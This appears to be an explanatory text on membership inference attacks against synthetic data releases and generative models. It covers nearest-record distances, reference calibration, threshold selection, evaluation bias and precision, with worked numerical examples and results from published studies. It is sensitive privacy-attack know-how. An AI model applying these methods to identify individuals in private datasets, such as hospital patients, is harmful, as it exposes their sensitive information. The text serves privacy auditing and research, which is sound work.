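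The median rule did best in three of the four columns, and its shortfall in the fourth is within the margin of error. Although the 2019 paper is best known for counting neighbours, this rule selects the same images as using d(x, S) with the median as the threshold. Half of the 200 candidates have a synthetic record within r and so score above zero, while the other half score zero. The attacker's top 100 are therefore the images whose nearest synthetic record is closer than the median.

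The 1% percentile does badly because the radius is too wide. It captures 10,000 images per candidate on average when there are a million synthetic images, as in most of Hilprecht and colleagues' experiments. Suppose training on an image adds five synthetic images close to it. A small radius that would otherwise hold one image then holds six. In the wide radius, the same five barely change a count in the thousands, which mostly reflects whether the digit has a common shape. A standard kernel density estimate, which lets every sample contribute, did no better than guessing in their tests.

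A small radius needs many samples, though, because otherwise almost none fall inside it. In the VAE experiments, the 1% percentile reached its best accuracy with about 10,000 samples, while accuracy at the 0.1% percentile was still improving at a million. An attacker who has only a published release can't draw more samples. In a release of 1,000 records, a radius at the 0.01% percentile contains 0.1 synthetic records per candidate on average, so most candidates tie at zero. The median rule adapts to the size of the release, since half the candidates always have a neighbour within r.

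Attacks that use the nearest-record distance also improve with more synthetic samples, but slowly. Against a GAN trained on 20,000 face photographs, Chen and colleagues' attack had an AUC of 0.51 with 64 samples, 0.54 with 20,000 and 0.55 with 100,000.

Later evidence from tabular data also slightly favours the nearest-record distance over the Monte Carlo count. Ward and colleagues ranked eight individual attacks and three combinations of attacks on 57 datasets, using nine generators and five random seeds. The nearest-record distance had a mean AUC rank of 5.7 out of 11, and the Monte Carlo count had 6.7.

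### Correcting for records that lie close to any output

A patient with common values lies close to almost any generator's output, and so does a photograph of a face against a plain background. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a reference generator, which they train on related data that excludes the target record. Its output shows how close synthetic data comes to the record when the record was not in the training data. The corrected score is

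L_cal(x) = L(x, target output) − L(x, reference output)

where each L is the distance from x to the nearest record in that output. A negative value means that x lies closer to the real release than to the reference output, which suggests membership. Chen and colleagues call this "calibration", but it is separate from choosing the threshold.

The correction can reverse the attacker's answer. Take one patient with common values and one with unusual values.

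| Patient | Distance to real release | Distance to reference output | L_cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common values | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unusual values | 5 | 8 | −3 |

A threshold of 3 on the plain distance flags the first patient as a member but not the second. A threshold of 0 on L_cal flags only the second, because the first patient is close to everything, while the second is much closer to the real release than expected for an unusual patient.

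Calibration addresses the main weakness of the pooled design. In the earlier example of ten patients, the first had a distance of 0 as a member and 2 as a non-member, the second had 3 and 5, and so on. The best single threshold was only 55% accurate. If the reference output lies at each patient's non-member distance (2, 5, 8 and so on), then L_cal is −2 for every member and 0 for every non-member. A single threshold of −1 then classifies all ten patients correctly, whether or not they are members. Real reference distances are noisy, so the improvement is smaller in practice.

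Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the correction. They derive that, if half the candidates are members, a candidate's probability of membership is approximately 1/(1 + e^(L_cal)). This gives 38% for the first patient in the table and 95% for the second. The derivation assumes that one reference generator can represent all the generators someone might have trained without x. The probabilities also depend on the units of distance, so doubling every distance would change them. It therefore seems safer to use L_cal as a score and set its threshold on shadow data than to convert it to a probability.

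The measured gains range from zero to almost 0.2. The table shows AUCs for attacks that use only generated samples and a reference generator. The Instagram data are users' locations over time, and MIMIC-III contains intensive-care records.

| Target generator | Training data | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 2,048 Instagram users | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| WGAN-GP | 2,048 MIMIC-III patients | 0.68 | 0.84 |
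| MedGAN | 2,048 MIMIC-III patients | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| PGGAN | 20,000 face photographs | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The 0.18 gain on Instagram is the largest they list for this kind of attack. They also describe a gain of 0.2 against VAEGAN, a hybrid of a VAE and a GAN, but the largest rise in the AUCs they list for it is from 0.63 to 0.76, for an attacker who has the generator's parameters. The sample-only attacks assume that the attacker does not know the target's design. For the medical records, WGAN-GP was the reference for MedGAN and vice versa. For the faces, the reference was always a PGGAN trained on a different collection of photographs, and that difference might partly explain the small gain there.

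With this correction, the attacker needs more auxiliary data, because it has to be divided into three parts instead of two. To set a threshold on L_cal, the attacker needs corrected distances for the shadow generator's members and non-members, and the reference generator must not have trained on either group. If it had trained on the non-members, its output would lie unusually close to them, which would raise the non-members' L_cal and make members look easier to separate than they are.

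A version that needs less computation skips the reference generator and subtracts the distance from x to the nearest record in a set of real reference records. Ward and colleagues call this version DCR-Diff, and it came last in their comparison of 11 methods, with a mean AUC rank of 7.8. However, their paper prints the formula as −d(x, S) − d(x, R), where R is the reference set, and it should add d(x, R) rather than subtract it. With the distances in the patient example, the printed formula gives −3.5 for the common patient and −13 for the unusual one, so it penalises unusual people, whom the correction is meant to help. If the code has the same error, the ranking is weak evidence about reference correction.

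In the benchmark that accompanies their simulation, Ward and colleagues found that DCR-Diff did better than the plain distance across 1,525 synthetic datasets, with a mean AUC rank of 4.1 among nine attacks, compared with 4.9. The plain distance did better on the runs with the most leakage, with a mean AUC of 0.579 over the 100 best runs, compared with 0.570 for DCR-Diff.

Counting neighbours allows a similar correction. *Data Plagiarism Index* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2024) mixes the synthetic and reference records, finds the K records nearest to x, and divides the number of synthetic ones by the number of reference ones. If 8 of the 10 nearest are synthetic and 2 are reference records, the score is 4, which suggests that the generator has copied from that area. Five of each gives 1, the expected score if the two sets are the same size and the generator has simply learned the population. The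 attacker has to choose K but not a radius, because the neighbourhood is smaller where records are denser. Density-ratio attacks make the same comparison using smooth estimates of each set's density around x.

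## Choosing the threshold from known members and non-members

Suppose the attacker has measured how far ten known members and ten known non-members lie from the nearest record in the shadow release.

| Group | Distances |
|---|---|
| Members | 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.50 |
| Non-members | 0.14, 0.21, 0.25, 0.29, 0.33, 0.37, 0.41, 0.46, 0.52, 0.60 |

Members tend to lie closer to the synthetic data, but the two groups overlap heavily. A member is closer than a non-member in 69 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.69. The best threshold τ depends on which mistakes the attacker most wants to avoid.

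### Rules for setting the threshold

The usual choice is the τ that gives the most correct answers. If a share π of the targets are members, the accuracy is

accuracy(τ) = π × TPR(τ) + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR(τ))

When π is one half, accuracy equals 1/2 + [TPR(τ) − FPR(τ)]/2, so the most accurate τ is the one that maximizes TPR(τ) − FPR(τ), which statisticians call Youden's index.

In the example, a threshold of 0.20 flags four members and one non-member, so its accuracy is 1/2 + (0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.65. Raising the threshold to 0.23, 0.28, 0.32 and then 0.36 adds one member and one non-member at each step, so the accuracy stays at 0.65. The five thresholds still suit different attackers. At 0.20, four of the five flagged records are members (80%). At 0.36, the attack finds twice as many members, but only eight of the 13 flagged records are members (62%).

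The assumed share of members matters more. If only 10% of the targets are members, the accuracy at 0.20 is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85, which is worse than the 0.90 from always answering no. The best τ is then just below 0.14, with an accuracy of 0.92.

An attacker who needs reliable flags can cap the false positive rate instead. They choose the share α of non-members they are willing to flag wrongly, then take the largest τ that flags no more than that share of the known non-members. With α = 20%, τ can rise to just under 0.25, and the attacker correctly flags five members. With α = 0, τ has to stay below 0.14, and the attacker flags only two.

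If the threshold flags none of the ten known non-members, the 95% upper limit on its true FPR is still about 26%. With a true FPR of f, the chance of flagging none of the ten is (1 − f)^10, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.26. To bring the limit below 1%, the attacker would need 299 known non-members with no false flags.

This rule uses only non-members, so it can work without a shadow generator. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi et al., 2021) applies it to classifiers, setting the threshold with records from the general population. At any given FPR, this attack found about as many members as the shadow-model attack, or more, with much less computation. For a synthetic release, an attacker could set the threshold from the distances between their auxiliary records and the release, provided that few of those records were in the private data.

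The median rule needs no known members or non-members. *Data Forensics in Diffusion Models* (2023) calculates accuracy by setting the threshold at the median score of all the records under test, and Hilprecht and colleagues' median rule is similar. The median of the 20 distances here is 0.30, and a threshold set there flags six members and four non-members. The rule assumes that half the candidates are members. If only 10 of 100 candidates are, it still flags 50 people, at least 40 of them wrongly. An attacker with a single target has no group to take a median from.

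Evaluators of synthetic health data often fix the cut-off in advance. In *Evaluating Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data Using Membership Disclosure*, Mosquera and Fang describe a Hamming distance of 5 as a common choice. A record then counts as a match if some synthetic record differs from it in at most five columns. A fixed cut-off makes studies easy to repeat, but it doesn't account for how many columns the table has or how close non-members are to the synthetic records.

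| Rule | τ in the example | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum accuracy, lowest of the tied values | 0.20 | 4 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Maximum accuracy, highest of the tied values | 0.36 | 8 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Flag no known non-member | 0.13 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Flag at most 20% of known non-members | 0.24 | 5 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Median of all candidates | 0.30 | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
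| Fixed in advance, for example at 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 | 8 | 0.60 |

All of these rules apply one threshold τ to every record. Ye and colleagues point out that a threshold taken from shadow models is tuned to detect a random member of a random model. The attack therefore relies on signals that most members share, and its success depends strongly on overfitting.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression* (2023) sets a separate threshold for each image. The score is the reconstruction loss, which measures how badly the diffusion model rebuilds an image. The attacker trains a small model, using images the diffusion model was not trained on, to predict a quantile of that loss for each image. If the attacker uses the 5% quantile, about one in 20 similar non-members would fall below the threshold, so a loss below it suggests membership. The attacker trains several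 such models and takes a majority vote. The same method applied to distances would give a patient with common values a lower τ than a patient with unusual ones.

In a per-record design, the attacker chooses τ from one target's distances to many synthetic datasets. In *Aim High, Stay Private*, the attacker plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. This plot is the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The attacker then picks the τ that best separates datasets generated with the target from those generated without it, and applies that threshold to a new synthetic dataset.

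### Why accuracy needs fresh records

The accuracy of 0.65 in the example is too optimistic because the attacker measured it on the same 20 records used to choose τ, and a threshold chosen this way partly fits chance patterns in those records. This bias can be calculated exactly when membership has no effect on distance.

A running total over the 20 distances, from smallest to largest, adds 1 for each member and subtracts 1 for each non-member. At each distance, the total is the number of members that a threshold there would flag, minus the number of non-members it would flag. With n records in each group, the threshold's accuracy is 1/2 + total/(2n). In the example, the total runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. It reaches its maximum of 3 at five distances, which are the five tied thresholds, each with an accuracy of 1/2 + 3/20 = 0.65.

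The peak divided by n is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D⁺ = max over τ of [TPR(τ) − FPR(τ)]

best accuracy = 1/2 + D⁺/2

If membership has no effect, every ordering of the n members and n non-members is equally likely. There are C(2n, n) orderings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. To count those whose total reaches k, take one and swap all the labels after the point where it first gets there. The total now ends at 2k instead of 0, so the new ordering contains n + k members. Each ordering with n + k members arises in this way exactly once, so

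P(D⁺ ≥ k/n) = C(2n, n + k) / C(2n, n)

With n = 10 and k = 3, this is 77,520/184,756 = 0.42, so an attacker with no signal would find a threshold with an accuracy of at least 0.65 in 42% of samples. Adding up the probabilities for k = 1 to 10 gives an average peak of 2.34, so the average best accuracy is 1/2 + 2.34/20 = 0.617. For larger groups, the average excess over 0.5 is close to (√(πn) − 1)/(4n), where π is here the constant 3.14.

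| Records in each group | Average best accuracy with no signal |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.617 |
| 100 | 0.542 |
| 1,000 | 0.514 |
| 10,000 | 0.504 |

The accuracy of 0.65 in the example is therefore no real evidence of a leak. The AUC of 0.69 is slightly better evidence because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, but random orderings still give an AUC at least that high about 8% of the time.

With 1,000 records in each group the bias is small, but so are many of the effects that researchers report. A reader who didn't know that the researcher had chosen τ on the test records would mistake an accuracy of 0.514 for a slight leak. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an evaluation that searches for the best threshold and computes the AUC on the same dataset. The search inflates any accuracy measured at the chosen threshold, but not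 the AUC.

The remedy is to divide the known members and non-members into three parts.

1. **Fit.** Use this part for everything that shapes the score, such as the scaling constants, the choice of distance function and any trained classifier.
2. **Calibrate.** Compute the scores of new records without changing the scoring method, and use them to choose τ.
3. **Test.** Apply τ once to records from neither of the other parts, and report the result.

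For example, *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* uses 397, 297 and 299 records of each class for the three parts. An attacker who uses a plain distance with fixed scaling has nothing to fit, so they need only the last two parts. Niederhametner's layout avoids this bias because the threshold comes from the auxiliary half and the test from the private half. However, the test then also depends on whether τ carries over to another generator.

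Splitting removes the bias but leaves fewer records for the test. With 299 of each class, an accuracy near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. A cap on the FPR is also approximate on new records. If the attacker places τ just below the smallest of ten non-member distances, a new non-member's distance is equally likely to take any of eleven places in the order, so the attack will wrongly flag 1 in 11 new non-members on average. If τ is set so that the attack flags one of the ten, the average on new non-members is 2 in 11, or 18%, rather than 10%.

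### The partitioning method and the F1 score

The partitioning method, in which data holders test their own generator against held-back records, also needs a cut-off. El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022), in *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data*, tested the version most common in health research. It treats any record within a Hamming distance of 5 of the synthetic data as a claimed member, then summarises the claims with the F1 score:

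F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the TPR. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high, and it ignores non-members that the attack correctly leaves unflagged. It also depends heavily on the share of members in the test set, which earlier studies usually set to one half. El Emam and colleagues argue that if an attacker draws targets at random from a population of N people, n of whom are in the private data, the share of members among the targets will be n/N on average.

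To check this, they treated four large datasets as whole populations and trained generators on 5,000, 15,000 or 25,000 records from each. They compared the partitioning estimate with the F1 score of a simulated attacker who drew 1,000 targets at random from the population. The two agreed only when the proportion of members in the partitioning test set was n/N, the fraction of the population used for training. For 5,000 of roughly 91,000 COVID-19 cases in Ontario, n/N is 0.055, and both F1 scores were about 0.10. If half the test set were members, an attacker could get an F1 score of 0.67 by labelling every record a member.

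Because flagging everyone needs no synthetic data, El Emam and colleagues use it as a baseline. Its recall is 1 and its precision is n/N, so

F_max = 2(n/N) / (1 + n/N)

M = (F1 − F_max) / (1 − F_max)

They call a release acceptable if M is at most 0.2, a limit they take from earlier work. The expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues agreed that evaluators should report F1 relative to a naive guess but remained uncertain about the 0.2 limit.

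M still depends on the cut-off. Here are the scores for the worked example, where half the records are members and F_max is 0.67.

| τ | Precision | Recall | F1 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 (flags everyone) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

M is lowest where every flag is correct and highest where the attack flags 18 of the 20 records, so a negative M does not show that a release is safe. The lowest M that El Emam and colleagues report is −1.42, for a synthetic version of a cancer trial with data on 773 people from a population of 1,310. That corresponds to an F1 score of 0.38. An attack that flagged 23% of the participants, with every flag correct, would have the same score.

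A loose cut-off causes the opposite problem. The Ontario table has only six columns, so a cut-off of 5 matches any record that shares at least one value with some synthetic record, and nearly every record must do so. With a tree-based generator, the F1 scores for the three training sizes were 0.104, 0.283 and 0.432, all within 0.001 of F_max. M is close to zero in each case, but when nearly everyone is flagged, we can't tell whether members lie closer to the synthetic records than non-members do. The highest M in these simulations was about 0.19, for 25,000 hospital discharge records from Washington state. That table has 17 columns, so the same cut-off is much stricter.

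Pilgram and colleagues found a related effect when they varied the number of columns. They trained a Bayesian network on 10,000 of 50,000 hospital records, grouped the numeric values into bins, and looked for exact matches on every combination of columns from a set of 20. F1 fell on average as they used more columns, eventually dropping below the 0.33 that an attacker would get by flagging everyone. An evaluator who tested only one large set of columns could therefore conclude that the attack was useless, while an attacker who matched on fewer columns might do better. Pilgram and colleagues suggest deciding which columns an attacker is likely to know, then testing subsets of those and reporting the highest risk.

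### Replacing the cut-off with two density curves

*Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, by Pathak, Basak and Jana, gives each record a probability of membership instead of a yes or no. A kernel density estimate places a small bell curve at each known distance and averages the curves into one smooth curve. The method builds one such curve for members, f_M, and another for non-members, f_N. If half the candidates are members, Bayes' theorem gives

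P(member | d) = f_M(d) / [f_M(d) + f_N(d)]

Scott's rule, the standard formula that Pathak and colleagues use, sets the width of the bell curves in the worked example. The probability of membership is then 70% at a distance of 0.10, 58% at 0.20 and 37% at 0.50. It falls below 50% at about 0.28, which is one of the five tied thresholds, so the smoothing in effect breaks the tie. These probabilities also depend on the share of candidates who are members. If only one in ten is a member, the probability at 0.10 falls from 70% to 20%.

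The attacker still needs a cut-off, usually a probability of 50%, to get a yes or no. If the two curves cross only once, this cut-off is equivalent to a threshold on distance. If the probability falls steadily with distance, it also ranks the records in the same order as distance, so the AUC is identical. An evaluator can draw a ROC curve directly from the distances, although Pathak and colleagues present ROC analysis as an advantage over distance-based attacks. The main gain from using probabilities is an estimate of how confident the attacker should be in each answer.

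They tested the method on four datasets: hospital records (MIMIC-IV), the 2011 census of England and Wales, Texas hospital stays (Texas-100X) and an online COVID-19 survey (Nexoid). For each dataset they trained six generators on one part of the records and kept the rest as non-members. They fitted the curves to 70% of the distances and tested them on the other 30%, between 48,000 and 277,540 distances per dataset. The table gives the accuracy in per cent; guessing would score 50.

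| Dataset | CTGAN | ADS-GAN | DPGAN | TabDDPM | TVAE | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 75.6 | 73.7 | 59.4 | 79.5 | 89.0 | 68.3 |
| UK Census | 50.1 | 49.9 | 57.9 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| Texas-100X | 84.0 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 50.5 | 78.3 | 97.5 |
| Nexoid | 50.8 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 58.5 |

These accuracies apply to an audit by the data holder, not an attack by an outsider. The method is fast because it doesn't train shadow generators. Computing the distances took 30 to 90 minutes, and scoring 48,000 hospital records then took 27 seconds on an ordinary processor. A per-record shadow attack on ten records took almost 21 hours on the same machine.

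Some of the attack's high accuracies are surprising, such as 71% against DPGAN on Texas-100X. DPGAN is differentially private, and one person should have little influence on it when it is trained on hundreds of thousands of records. This could be real leakage, but the same result would appear if the two halves of the data differed in some way other than membership. An evaluator could check by training a classifier to tell the halves apart without using the synthetic data. If the split is random, the classifier should do no better than guessing.

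The F1 scores from these tests again depend on how many people the attack flags as members. The attack's accuracy was 50.1%, barely better than guessing, for both TabDDPM on the census and DPGAN on Nexoid, yet the F1 scores were 0.633 and 0.042 respectively. With equal numbers of members and non-members, these figures imply that the attack flagged about 86% of the census records but only 2% of the Nexoid records.

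Pathak and colleagues also argue that some people in the census data face a serious risk even though the attack's accuracy is near chance. They base this on true positive rates of 0.1 to 1.0, which they read off the ROC curves at an FPR of one in a million. Those rates are probably a product of how the curves were drawn. The test set has only about 85,000 non-members, so the smallest nonzero FPR it can measure is about 12 in a million. The distances also take only 7 to 14 different values on this dataset, so each ROC curve is a few points joined by lines. An attack that caught even 10% of members with almost no false positives would be about 55% accurate, but the measured accuracy was 50% for four of the six generators.

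A version for outside attackers works without known members. It splits the auxiliary records at a chosen percentile of distance, labels the closer ones "supposed members" and the others "supposed non-members", and fits a curve to each group. The attacker still has to choose a cut-off, and the labels add no information about membership beyond the distances. Pathak and colleagues report higher F1 scores than with a plain cut-off, especially at high percentiles. On MIMIC-IV, however, those scores only approach 0.67, which an attacker could get by flagging everyone as a member.

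## Applying the threshold to the real release

To test a target record t, the attacker measures d(t, R), the distance from t to the nearest record in the real release R, using the same distance function and scaling constants as before. If the distance is equal to or less than the threshold τ, they answer "member". With the earlier threshold of 0.20, they would answer "member" for a target at distance 0.17 and "non-member" for one at 0.23.

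At that threshold, the attack flagged 40% of the known members and 10% of the known non-members. Suppose those rates also hold for the real release, and the target has a 50% chance of being a member before the attack is run. If the attack flags the target, that chance rises to 80% (0.4/(0.4 + 0.1)). If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 40% (0.6/(0.6 + 0.9)). The second result is much weaker evidence because the attack fails to flag 60% of members as well as 90% of non-members.

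### What has to match

These probabilities rest on the assumption that the share of members within τ of the release is the same for the shadow and real releases, and that the same is true of non-members. Many differences between the shadow and target generators can change those shares.

| What differs | Example | Who lies further from the real release than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The private patients are more varied than the attacker's | Everyone |
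| Release size | The real release has fewer records | Everyone |
| Preprocessing | The data holder groups ages into bands before training | Everyone |
| Training-set size | The target generator trained on more records | Members |
| Architecture | The target generator copies its training records less closely | Members |
| Training length | The target generator made fewer passes over its data | Members |

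In all six examples, the attack misses more members than the attacker expects. The opposite differences have less consistent effects. A larger release causes false flags, but a target generator that overfits more than the shadow did helps the attacker, because more members fall within τ while non-members' distances barely change.

Suppose the attacker set τ on a shadow release of 2,000 records, but the real release has 1,000. In a table with two numeric columns, halving the number of synthetic records multiplies the nearest-record distances by about √2, or 1.41. Here is the effect on the ten members and ten non-members from the earlier example, with τ still at 0.20.

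| | 2,000 synthetic records | 1,000 synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| Five closest members | 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22 | 0.11, 0.16, 0.21, 0.27, 0.31 |
| Two closest non-members | 0.14, 0.21 | 0.198, 0.30 |
| Members flagged | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Non-members flagged | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Two members have moved past the threshold, so the attacker now misses them. With ten columns, the distances would grow by only 7%, but the attacker would still miss one of the four.

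Every distance grew by the same factor, so the order of the records is unchanged and the AUC is still 0.69. A threshold of 0.28 would flag the same five records as before. A high AUC on the target generator therefore doesn't show that τ was in the right place. *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, fits an attack classifier on a shadow pool, applies it to a separate target pool of the same size and reports the AUC. That tests how well the scores rank new records, but not whether a cut-off chosen in advance would work.

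The attacker can easily avoid the release-size error by counting the records in the real release and drawing the same number from the shadow generator. Guépin and colleagues expect a release with fewer records than the training set to weaken the attack even when the shadow release is the same size, because it contains less information, but they didn't test this. The size of the training set and the length of training are harder to match because the attacker can't see them in the release.

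The attacker can check part of the assumption. If few of their auxiliary records were in the private data, the share of those records within τ of the real release estimates the false positive rate on that release. If this share is 20% instead of 10%, they can lower τ. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the auxiliary population matches the private one. The check doesn't measure the true positive rate, because that would require known members of the private data.

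When Guépin and colleagues replaced real auxiliary data with records from the target generator, attack accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points. When they artificially removed double counting, accuracy rose above the level for real data, so the synthetic records' imperfect match to the population was probably not the main cause of the drop.

### Carrying a threshold from shadow to target

Pang and Wang (2025) tested this step on images in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available text-to-image model, by continuing its training on a small new dataset. By default, they used 100 images to fine-tune each target model. The images came from CelebA-Dialog (faces), WIT (a varied collection of captioned images) or MS COCO (everyday scenes).

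To test an image, the attacker enters its caption, has the model generate several images, and measures how similar they are to the original. The attacker first does this on a shadow model to choose the threshold τ by Youden's index, then applies τ to the similarity scores from the target model. High similarity suggests membership, so the attacker flags images that score at or above τ as members.

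Pang and Wang ran four versions of the attack. The attacker either had the original caption or had to generate one, and their auxiliary images either included some of the target's training images or didn't. They report that all four attacks exceeded an AUC of 0.7, and that moving τ by 0.02 did little harm. In their detailed results, however, the threshold attack's AUCs on WIT were only 0.66 to 0.69, compared with 0.82 to 0.88 on CelebA-Dialog and 0.74 to 0.84 on MS COCO.

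Accuracy is better evidence than AUC here because it depends on the threshold τ. On CelebA-Dialog, an attacker with the caption but none of the training images was right about 75% of the time. So a threshold can carry over from a shadow model to a target it closely resembles, at least when the models are as overfitted as these, which were trained for 500 epochs on their 100 images.

The attack also queries the model, so the attacker can request images that match the target's caption, which someone with only a fixed release cannot do. The work dates from 2023, and its accuracy may not apply to current generators or to tables.

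The shadow model's architecture may not have to match the target's exactly. Pang and Wang also trained shadows from Kandinsky, an image generator with a different design, and used a classifier instead of τ. On WIT and MS COCO, the attack's success changed by at most three percentage points. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) found a minimal effect when the shadow and target were image classifiers with different architectures. Neither test used a distance threshold, which is more sensitive to a shift in scale than a ranking is.

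A threshold also has to work on records the attacker did not use to set it. Liang and You tested this on large diffusion models in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*. They set thresholds on 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members, capping the false positive rate at 1%, and then applied them to another 5,000 images on the same model. The scores came from the model's training loss, so these attacks needed access to the model.

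In the three setups where members and non-members came from similar sources and the model had trained on each image only once, the thresholds' false positive rate on the new images never exceeded 1.3%, but they detected at most 2.1% of members. Attacks that used a trained classifier separated members from non-members perfectly in the first set of images, then wrongly flagged between 10% and 43% of non-members in the second. One advantage of the simple attack is that a single cut-off is much less prone to overfitting than a classifier with many parameters.

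### How often a flag is right

Even a threshold that carries over perfectly can produce mostly false flags if few of the candidates are members. Suppose the attacker tests N people, and a share π of them are members. The attack correctly flags π·N·TPR members and wrongly flags (1 − π)·N·FPR non-members. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

For the example threshold, with a TPR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0.1, the results for 1,000 candidates are as follows.

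| Share of members (π) | Members | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 99 | 4% |

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds that a flag is correct = [π/(1 − π)] × [TPR/FPR]

Here TPR/FPR is 4, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by four, whatever the starting odds. If 1% of candidates are members, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and TPR/FPR would have to be 99 for a flag to be as likely right as wrong. A low FPR therefore matters more than a high TPR when members are rare. If the FPR turned out to be 0.2 on the real release, precision at π = 10% would fall from 31% to 18%.

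The right value of π depends on what the attacker already knows. For one hospital's dataset, it might be far below 1% for a random city resident, but above 50% for someone the attacker knows was treated there for the disease in question.

*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition on tabular diffusion models. The best attack without access to the model found 25% of members at an FPR of 10% on single tables of bank transactions. Half the candidates were members, so by the formula about 71% of those it flagged were members. This precision would fall to 22% if one candidate in ten were a member, and to 2.5% if one in a hundred were.

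Real attackers might do worse, because the organisers used the true labels of the test records to choose one cut-off that gave an FPR of 10% across the combined scores for all 20 target models. This tests whether scores are comparable across models, but not whether a threshold carries over from shadow models.

### The likelihood-ratio attack under realistic conditions

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues examined both problems together in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, targets classifiers. For each record, the attacker fits one bell curve to the confidence of shadow models trained on the record and another to the confidence of those trained without it. The score is the likelihood of the target model's confidence under the first curve divided by its likelihood under the second.

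The researchers trained 256 shadow models and used each one as the target in turn. For each of the other 255, they found the threshold that gave a chosen ("nominal") FPR, then used the median of those thresholds as τ. They compared three ways of training the classifiers: a standard method, one with stronger measures against overfitting, and one that added transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on a large general dataset. The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 for the version of LiRA that uses both curves.

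| Nominal FPR | Training | TPR | Achieved FPR | Precision, π = 10% | Precision, π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Standard | 3.99% | 0.002% | 99% | 95% |
| 0.001% | Less overfitting | 0.22% | 0.033% | 91% | 67% |
| 0.001% | Less overfitting, transfer learning | 0.08% | 0.017% | 71% | 49% |
| 0.1% | Standard | 10.2% | 0.101% | 92% | 51% |
| 0.1% | Less overfitting | 2.83% | 0.189% | 73% | 22% |
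| 0.1% | Less overfitting, transfer learning | 0.56% | 0.112% | 37% | 5% |

At the stricter setting, the achieved FPR averaged 33 times the nominal one for the less overfitted models. When the researchers instead set τ on the target model's own labelled records, they measured no false positives and a precision of 100%. That perfect score is partly an artefact of the sample size. Each model had about 25,000 non-members, so a single false positive would give an FPR of 0.004%, and a cap of 0.001% therefore allows none.

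The errors are also spread unevenly across targets, which the average precision doesn't show. For the less overfitted models at the stricter setting, the standard deviation of the achieved FPR was 0.466%, many times its average of 0.033%. Most targets must therefore have had very few false flags and a small number a great many, and an attacker with one target model can't tell which kind they have. The average precision across targets was 91% at π = 10%, but if we pool the flags from all targets by putting the average TPR and FPR into the formula, only 43% are correct.

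Transferring τ did much less damage at a nominal FPR of 0.1%. For standard models at π = 1%, precision was 51% whether τ came from the shadow models or from the target. For the other two training methods, the TPRs measured with target-based thresholds imply precisions of 22% and 5%, the same as in the table. Precision is low here almost entirely because members are rare.

Jebreel and colleagues attribute the drift to overlap. When a model generalises well, its confidence in members and non-members is similar, so a very low FPR requires a τ far into the tail of the distribution, where the exact shape depends on chance differences in training. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) used a looser nominal FPR of 1% and averaged the thresholds from 10 simulated targets. The FPR on real targets stayed close to 1%. However, *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) found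 that the confidence scores of shadow classifiers deviated noticeably from those of the target.

All these percentages are for classifiers, so they aren't estimates for synthetic data. The precision formula still applies, because it holds for any yes-or-no test. An attacker or auditor can also check τ the same way, by training several shadow generators, treating each as the target in turn, and comparing the achieved rates with the planned ones. The overlap explanation probably applies to distances too, since members and non-members often lie almost equally close to synthetic data, but that needs testing on generators.

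### When members and non-members come from different sources

A mismatch between members and non-members, like the one between the two hospitals' patients in the earlier example, can also distort the test of an attack. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) simulated this by drawing non-members from a shifted distribution, which made the attack look stronger than it was.

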